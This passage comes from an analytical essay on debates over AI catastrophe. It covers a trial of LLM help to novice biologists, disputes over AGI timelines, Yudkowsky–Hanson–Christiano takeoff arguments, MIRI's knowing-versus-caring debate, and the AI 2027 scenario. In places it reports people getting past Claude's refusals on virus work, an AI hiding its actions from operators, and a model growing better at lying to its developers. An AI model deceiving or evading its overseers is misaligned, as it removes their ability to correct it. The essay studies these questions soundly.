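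Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to this than LeCun does, because most of their defences come before the attack. They point out that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials, whether or not the customer used AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND also recommends screening, but wants to restrict access to the AI as well because no single safeguard can be enough.

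### The laboratory trial

LeCun in 2024 and Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 both compared what AI offers a bioterrorist with what the internet already offers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks without being taught how. Together, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

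The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

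The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The AI group did slightly better on the researchers' other measurements. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after the trial to make up for the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

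AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding problems in biology from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice and novices couldn't recognise it. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors. They also report that models from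 2026 give more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result may already be out of date.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience was never much protection, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher, but only about one in fifteen of that group completed all three central tasks.

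A skeptic can reasonably infer from this evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give novices a dramatic advantage in the laboratory, and that a model's high score on a biology test is poor evidence of what an amateur could do with it. But the trial was too small to show that AI adds nothing. Someone who is concerned can reasonably infer that a modest effect is more likely than none, and that better models could have a larger one, though the trial doesn't prove either. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the steps into a complete project.

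### Help for people who already have skills

The trial also leaves out the people AI may help most. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk depends on whom the tools help, and the typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, thinks the more immediate concern is organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. She says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI amplifies these organisations' existing expertise instead of replacing it.

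In September 2026, according to the same article, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some found ways around the restrictions after Claude refused. These cases show that skilled people want such help, but the researchers may not have meant harm, since legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. In an alleged plot in India the previous year, police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn about making a poison. The intent seems clearer in that case, but it isn't known whether the chatbots helped.

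### From mass death to extinction

Even a terrible attack could fall far short of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.9 percent of eight billion people would leave eight million survivors. The 2022 forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and to reach that threshold a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million, including people on remote islands. But a collapse from which humanity never recovers is also an existential catastrophe, and nobody knows whether eight million scattered survivors could rebuild. Marcus's "utterly disrupted" civilization might or might not qualify as such a collapse.

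Tegmark answered in The Hub that a sufficiently advanced AI could do a year's research in nine hours, so somebody could ask it to develop a weapon that would kill everyone. The novices in the trial had no such AI. A skeptic who thinks one is many decades away can agree with Tegmark that a mass murderer would use it this way and still see no reason to worry now.

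## When, rather than whether: the dispute over dates

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People may one day settle Mars and eventually crowd it, so Ng left open the possibility of dangerous AI. He meant that it was too far off for anyone to do useful work on it.

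By 2023 Ng was using a different argument. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng replied on Twitter that AI would be a key part of the solution to pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so people should develop it faster. After talking with Hinton a few weeks later, he agreed that AI scientists should look for a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had, though he could still expect them to conclude that the risk is tiny.

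Other skeptics also accept that machines could match people. Mitchell said in Toronto that this was possible in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor told Asterisk that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, though they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In New Delhi on 19 February 2026, LeCun doubted that the next important step would be an entity that surpasses human intelligence in every domain, "although that will happen at some point" (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026; another transcript garbles this passage). LeCun has spent much of his career trying to build such machines, so this was not a concession.

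### Two reversals in 2023

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times he used to think that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He added, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

Around the same time, he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so he suspected it had a better way of learning. Copies of a digital system can also share whatever any of them learns, which brains can't do.

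Hinton therefore brought his date forward because his view of the technology had changed. If he had done so only because companies were spending more, he would have had less reason to change his mind about whether people could stay in control.

Bengio's reversal depended more on the date. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, "previously thought to be decades or even centuries away", could now arrive within a few years or decades. The short end of that range worried him most, because he thought people would need more than five years to prepare. He already knew about the danger, but in the 2019 thread he had expected people to learn to handle it in the future, and the new date left them much less time to do so.

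### LeCun's dates

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he drew the opposite lesson from the same language models. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he wrote on X that it would take several years, if not a decade, and noted that this was close to the forecast of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He added that it could take much longer. Read strictly, the two statements conflict, because in March he had ruled out anything sooner than a decade.

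His statements in 2026 were mostly about what wouldn't happen. In January he said that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*), which rules out a method but doesn't set a date. In his keynote in New Delhi on 18 February, he said human-level AI was still years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

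The next day, a moderator asked whether people would create the smartest mind in history within our lifetime. "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine," LeCun said. He was 65, so if he lives to 85, his answer allows for a date after about 2046 but doesn't rule out an earlier one. Later in the same conversation he said, "We're still very far from that," then immediately, "We're not very far. We're getting close, right?" He may have been correcting himself. He was clear only that superintelligent systems wouldn't arrive within two years.

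In June, Yann LeCun told the VivaTech conference that his start-up's approach might lead to systems that reason and plan, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) also reports that he ruled out "a country of geniuses in a data center next year", a phrase that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses for powerful AI. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity. He added that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so no system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and take over.

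LeCun has consistently rejected dates within the next year or two and said that language models alone won't reach human-level AI. Otherwise, the dates he has implied range from the late 2020s to after his own death. He sounds most hopeful when he describes his own approach and least hopeful when he describes his competitors'. This fits his beliefs about the two technologies, but it also serves his commercial interests, since his company had just raised $1.03 billion to pursue his approach. Altman and Amodei, who give much earlier dates, also have a commercial interest because they run companies that sell language models. Amodei said at Davos that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

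LeCun could also be right that language models are a dead end but wrong that human-level AI is distant, because somebody may soon find another way to build it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with him at Davos that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AI, and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. But he still put human-level AI five to ten years away.

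### Whose record is worse

LeCun defended his caution in Delhi by saying that whenever scientists discovered a new way to build AI, people predicted that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years, and that they had been wrong four or five times in 70 years. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo counters that skeptics have repeatedly predicted that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, was about to stall, and that developers overcame every barrier the skeptics named within a couple of years.

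Both records could be accurate if developers keep overcoming barriers and then finding more. LeCun's list of failed predictions also doesn't rule out that a similar prediction could soon come true.

The two men come closest to a direct disagreement over how much data machines need. LeCun asks why a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice but no car can teach itself in that time, even though companies have recorded millions of hours of driving. Kokotajlo considers this inefficiency the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier to AI progress. But he thinks it matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data, and he expects machines to automate that research first. If he is right, machines that still learn inefficiently could speed up the research that fixes the problem.

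### Mitchell and Marcus

Mitchell writes about why forecasts fail and tends not to make her own. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she wrote that people mistake success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. She borrowed an old comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be getting closer to the moon. Two years later she said that "you never know" what will happen far in the future, which is consistent with her doubts about forecasting. Those doubts don't support the decades of safety that other skeptics count on, because they apply to distant dates as well as near ones.

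Marcus was more specific, offering Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that artificial general intelligence wouldn't arrive by the end of 2029. But neither his 2023 warning about terrorists nor his higher P(doom) in 2025 rested on a shorter forecast. Someone can become more worried about AI while still thinking that general intelligence is a long way off.

### The medians behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Despite the title, none of them then had a median as early as 2027. (A person's median is the date by which they think something has a 50 percent chance of happening.) Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that it had moved later by the time they published. The team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years.

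The most likely year can fall well before the median. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, and spreads the other half thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with newer forecasts based on medians. This made the delay look longer than it was.

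| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | not given |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | not given |

The April 2026 dates are approximate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the two men moved their medians a year and a half earlier, so the April dates are their January medians minus that amount. The two men cited faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

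Skeptics could fairly treat the longer dates of late 2025 as a concession about speed, but they would then have to count April's revision against their own position. Both changes are much smaller than earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median forecast was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by November 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

Some of these numbers measure different things. Kokotajlo's figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for the date when AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs. The joint essay of November 2025 discussed strong AGI, which has to be faster and cheaper than people as well as equally capable. The 2026 updates estimate when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

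They also forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A headline that reports any of these as the date of "AGI" can be wrong by years.

In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter forecasts. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. The group admitted that it hadn't previously been clear about this.

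They also published a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. They define *u* as how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assume that *u* − 1, the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guesses that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date around May 2028.

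He treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value of *u* today. Starting there would move the date to the spring of 2030. Keeping his starting value but doubling the five months to ten would give the same date, within a few months. Making both changes would move it to about the beginning of 2034.

Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave almost the same date as two others, which were based on task lengths and company revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same few people guessed the important numbers for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased anyway.

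AI researchers as a group have expected a much longer wait. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the respondents' combined forecast, a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

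That date is about 14 to 18 years later than the medians Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in April 2026. "Every task" includes physical work, so the stricter definition may explain part of the gap, and some of the researchers may have moved to earlier dates since 2023. The rest of the gap seems to come mainly from disagreement about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

### From "not soon" to "not a threat"

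If the surveyed researchers are right, Ng's joke implies that people can ignore the danger for now, and the speakers in Toronto argued about dates as if that followed. Russell rejected this reasoning in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in half a century, nobody would call it too soon to worry, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to prepare a defence. He thought a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe was a better comparison than overpopulation there.

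The asteroid comparison shows that a distant danger is still a danger, but not that people should start work on AI's dangers now, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and engineers know what they have to deflect. LeCun's comparison with making turbojets safe in 1930 addresses this difference. If nobody has invented the dangerous system, researchers may spend years protecting people from the wrong design. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the endpoint of a gradual route to strong AGI too remote to be "reasonably foreseen and planned for".

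Early work can be useful, though. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes how people trained a simulated robot by watching pairs of short clips of it and choosing the one closer to what they wanted. The robot learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a rule for it. OpenAI later used the same technique to make ChatGPT follow instructions, although the 2017 experiments didn't involve chatbots. One success can't show how often this happens, but it shows that researchers can make useful progress before they know the final design.

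The case for waiting also depends on the chance that advanced AI arrives early, not just on a person's best guess of the date. Suppose making it safe takes ten years of work. Someone whose median is 2050 might still think there is a 10 percent chance that it arrives within ten years, before the work would be finished if everyone waited. The AI Futures Project reasons this way when it writes that AGI "might be built soon, and thus we should be prepared". People can accept this argument and still reject the shortest forecasts. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, gives Anthropic's prediction only about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

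Waiting is more reasonable if the date is distant enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Someone confident of the 2450 date can leave the problem to later generations, who will know far more about it.

Most skeptics, including LeCun, don't claim that much confidence. His case for waiting depends on his claim that progress will be gradual. If engineers spend many years with recognisable but weak versions of the dangerous design, they can do the safety work then, even if the first version appears next year. If that period is short, a date as late as 2060 helps little, because researchers would still have to rush most of the work at the end.

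*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which machines go from fully automating coding to being far better than the best humans at every cognitive task in about a year. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to learn how to align such machines.

It is unclear whether anyone can tell in advance which of them is right. The blog Second Thoughts claimed that the fast and slow views don't diverge in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected in the comments that plenty of evidence would appear before then, and the blogger changed the sentence to say they don't diverge "much". But Lifland also worried that this evidence would need careful interpretation, and that people wouldn't change their minds without obvious, conclusive evidence.

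## What those who warn of catastrophe gave up

Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone else in this dispute, so he has had more chances to be wrong in public. He has argued at length about how suddenly machines will overtake people, first with Hanson, who expected slow and widely shared progress, and then with Christiano, who shares his fear of catastrophe but expects more warning.

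### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote the blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. They mainly debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement might let one system leave everyone else far behind. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and each invention makes others possible.

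Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky (2017) recalls the exchange in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Hanson thought the basic design of a mind mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky answered that humans seemed to have a better design than chimpanzees and had gained a great deal from it. Hanson replied that this was a one-time gain from the ability to build up knowledge through culture.

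Hanson and Yudkowsky held a live debate on the same themes at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* notes that Hanson wrote about the subject again in 2014. They were still arguing in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It had a single neural network, ran on four of Google's specialised chips and used none of the knowledge people had built up over centuries of play. After three days it played better than any human.

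Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because human knowledge was supposed to be what kept machines from improving so fast. He also admitted that he wouldn't have predicted the original AlphaGo's success, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He was admitting an error but not conceding to Hanson, who had expected even slower progress than he did.

Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that one capable program relying mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be. He said the best evidence would come from broad systems, and that the human brain was arguably one. In an earlier exchange about Go, he had accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big advance, but said that most progress comes from many small advances.

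By Hanson's standard, language models are better evidence than Go programs because their abilities are broad. One fairly simple design works for law, chemistry and poetry, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But developers train these models on an enormous store of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. Rival developers have also stayed close behind the leaders, and both facts fit Hanson's view better.

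### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2021

Yudkowsky's largest concession came in September 2021, when he answered questions from anonymous participants in an online chat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), where he works, published the transcript that November. He said reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was, because simple systems had become general so quickly when developers gave them more computing power.

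The same surprise led him to give up part of his case. He had told Hanson that recursive self-improvement would make rapid gains possible. He now said that developers might get somewhat past human level without it, just by scaling up, and he conceded outright that self-improvement was among the "old tricks that I thought would be necessary". This possibility made it more plausible to him that people could "hang out at interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before any foom began, though he added that it wasn't clear this helped.

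Skeptics can reasonably think it does help, because LeCun's plan depends on engineers having time to test weaker machines. Later in the chat, Yudkowsky explained why he expected lessons from such machines to fail. Suppose developers teach a young AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then make it far more capable without retraining it. It will probably work out that the answer is 4, because its general skill at arithmetic will outweigh what it was taught about those contexts. He expected training against manipulating people to wear off in the same way.

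The analogy is weaker than it looks, because better reasoning would expose a false sum but wouldn't show an aversion to manipulation to be a mistake. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could become far more intelligent and keep that aversion. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the machine having some other goal that manipulation would serve. One participant doubted that such a goal would stay hidden, since a system would need deep corrections just to be useful, and its designers would probably notice the fault while the system was still weak.

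### Gradual or abrupt takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that takeoff would be gradual. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, and the two then discussed it in a conversation that MIRI (2021) published on 22 November.

Christiano, who has spent much of his career on alignment, wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before a superintelligent machine exists, rather than after. He did not claim that such a machine would be safe. The disagreement bears on the last two claims in the argument for catastrophe, that mistakes may be impossible to correct and that society may respond too late. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can hope for more warnings and more chances to learn from errors, and still fear that people will waste them.

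He proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, roughly the usual rate, it takes 23 years. People would live through several years of very fast growth before output began doubling within a year. Yudkowsky expected no such period. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5 percent a year until everyone dies within the same three seconds.

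Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky granted the first claim. He wrote that "there is always some step of the process" that looks continuous, and that historians will always be able to find a forerunner. But he rejected the second claim, because a small difference in ability can make a large difference in results. For example, an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile was almost able to sustain one.

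In his more worrying example, an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would behave well because its operators might still catch it. An AI that could hide everything would not have that reason to hold back. If he is right, a skeptic can't treat the weaker system's good behaviour as evidence about how the stronger one will behave, even if engineers move gradually from one to the other.

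Yudkowsky also thought regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's effects from showing up in the growth figures. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so a machine that did it in an hour would save almost no time while approval took months. He therefore expected no warning in the economic data. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar observation about slow adoption but find it reassuring.

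Yudkowsky said chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano's essay grants that this leap from chimpanzees to humans contrasts starkly with how technology normally develops. He attributed the leap to evolution not optimizing chimpanzees for usefulness. Developers are trying to make AI useful, he argued, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI might develop differently from apes, not that its development will be smooth.

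Yudkowsky granted that current methods are somewhat closer to Christiano's picture. They produce systems that pick up shallow skills across many fields, as GPT-3 had, without first acquiring a deep general intelligence like ours. He also recorded evidence for each side as it appeared. On 19 October he noted "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer", and on 3 November he said that if reports about EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games, were true, they would falsify Christiano's view of cutting-edge AI. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. The two also recorded forecasts about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

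Skeptics who expect gradual progress can therefore cite one of the leading alignment researchers in support, though he doesn't conclude that gradual progress makes AI safe.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Early writing about alignment often described machines that obey too literally. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building. You wish for her to be far from its centre, so the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

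GPT-4, released in March 2023, rarely misunderstands what people mean by a request. When asked how to get someone out of a burning building, it assumes that the person should come out alive. Many people concluded that MIRI's theory had failed, and that MIRI should admit alignment was easier than it had claimed. MIRI's researchers answered that they had never doubted a machine could understand what people want, only that it would care.

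Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought both sides had missed something. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI progress, separated three achievements:

1. The system understands human values somewhere inside itself.
2. People can get a usable statement of those values out of it, one that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would.
3. The system tries to bring good outcomes about.

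He agreed that MIRI had never called the first one hard, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 had achieved the third. He argued that MIRI had called the second one hard and that GPT-4 was already fairly good at it, because anyone could describe an outcome to the model and ask whether it was good. In principle, engineers could use those answers as another machine's objective.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict which outcomes people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting it to prefer those outcomes. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might belong in such a machine but give no reason to expect that anyone can build it. Barnett protested that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was arguing against.

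The old texts partly support each side. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and Barnett quoted this to show that MIRI had expected trouble with the second achievement. Soares replied by citing the paper's abstract, which says that a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". So MIRI had distinguished between knowing and caring before GPT-4 appeared. But it had also said that specifying values was hard, and in 2023 it put much less emphasis on that claim without retracting it.

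Soares also answered more directly that judging ethical dilemmas as well as a person does isn't the same as picking out something "robustly worth optimizing for". As with LeCun's guardrails, GPT-4's moral judgements could be right about every case people think to ask about and still miss something that a powerful planner would find. Barnett asked Soares to name something in this area that people could do and upcoming models couldn't. He predicted that a model trained only on pre-1990 text and asked what superintelligent machines should do wouldn't come up with an idea such as having them work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. He called this prediction only loosely relevant, and he put choosing the right goal at less than a fifth of the problem.

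### What MIRI's researchers granted

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made the clearest concession. He said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general, and that this was "an update to some of our models of AI". Yudkowsky wrote that they "did not expect GPT-4 to happen". In 2010 he had replied "Well said" to another commenter's suggestion that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

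Barnett guessed that this forecasting error explained the rest. If machines came to understand language only just before they became superintelligent, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make them safe. Because the understanding came early, people may have that time. Bensinger replied that early understanding would be good news only if somebody had a way to use it. One commenter suggested making systems reason in text that people can read. Bensinger said MIRI had pursued a project of that kind, but he denied that such ideas solved a major part of the problem.

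One possible reason to expect that a machine wouldn't share our values is that it would develop with hardly any exposure to humanity. Soares made the smaller concession that this reason doesn't apply to language models, but he didn't remember anyone relying on it.

None of the three conceded that machines would care. Another commenter explained why better understanding might not even make it more likely. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that every extra bit of information needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the system ends up with it:

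| | Bits to describe what people want | Bits to describe a harmful goal | How much likelier the harmful goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak understanding of the world | 40 | 30 | 1,024 times |
| Strong understanding of the world | 20 | 10 | 1,024 times |

The invented numbers illustrate how both goals can become much easier to describe while the odds between them stay the same. The commenter did take some encouragement from language models, because they suggest that a goal of pure prediction might be fairly simple. That would help Bengio's proposal.

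AI training could be more likely than evolution to produce goals that match what it selects for. If a system learns early what "helpful" and "honest" mean, training may build its goals from those existing concepts. Evolution couldn't do this with our ancestors because they had no concept of genetic fitness.

Another commenter in the thread asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and wanting it is valid, but it doesn't by itself show which of the two a given system does. Barnett himself said there was no strong evidence either way about how hard it is to make a system care.

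A year later Barnett stood by his argument but said he had worded it carelessly. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, saying that language models usually do what their users mean, so the old fear of rigidly literal machines doesn't fit them. One reviewer of the post, who shared many of MIRI's concerns, wrote that in 2007 "we" thought nobody could safely get approximate human values into a convenient form, and that by 2023 "we" had learned otherwise.

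### Useful systems and early alarms

When Yudkowsky defended calls to pause AI development in a 2023 interview (*Eliezer Yudkowsky*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the public might hear them as crying wolf, because current systems weren't dangerous yet. "And nobody is saying they are," Yudkowsky answered. This conceded nothing, since his warnings were about much more capable machines. Yet skeptics can fairly point out that in 2008 he had expected general ability and runaway self-improvement to arrive close together, and that by 2023 millions of people were using a fairly general system to write emails.

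Protein folding can be read in the same two ways. Yudkowsky said in the 2021 chat that he had predicted as early as 2008 that a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that people had doubted him. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far short of superintelligence, had since done it. He took this as proof that the doubters had underestimated what intelligence can do. A skeptic could answer that an ability he had associated with superintelligence appeared in a laboratory tool with no goals of its own.

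In 2021 he also expected artificial general intelligence to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games by planning ahead, than like GPT-3. A planner that pursues a fixed score resembles the genie and the broom much more than a chatbot does. Language models became the leading general systems instead. But developers have since trained them to carry out long tasks as agents, so a literal-minded maximiser may still appear.

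Yudkowsky's plainest retraction was on a minor point that no skeptic's case depended on. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against a human champion, he wrote that truly superhuman play might look like an even game to human experts until the machine won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky (2016) added a note in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" the post.

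When Yudkowsky explained why he had failed to foresee GPT-4, he said that "intermediate trajectories are harder to predict than endpoints". That is often true, as when a chess player is sure that a grandmaster will beat her but cannot predict a single move. But she is sure because of the results of many earlier games, and there have been no earlier superintelligences to learn from. Also, if the good behaviour of today's systems is weak evidence of where AI is heading, as this defence implies, then their bad behaviour is weaker evidence than those who warn of catastrophe would like.

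## The written agreement between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Most of the concessions so far come from interviews, comment threads and transcripts, and readers have had to work out how much each speaker meant to concede. In November 2025, two teams with opposing forecasts published a list of points they agreed on, in wording both had revised.

### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines an American company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI's help, and by January 2027 they improve three times as fast. In March, 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. Progress is still only four times as fast, because research involves more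 than coding. By the end of 2027, AI outperforms every human at every task. Meanwhile, China steals a model, and OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether training has made Agent-3 more honest or just better at lying. The story has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that vaguer claims are more likely to be true.

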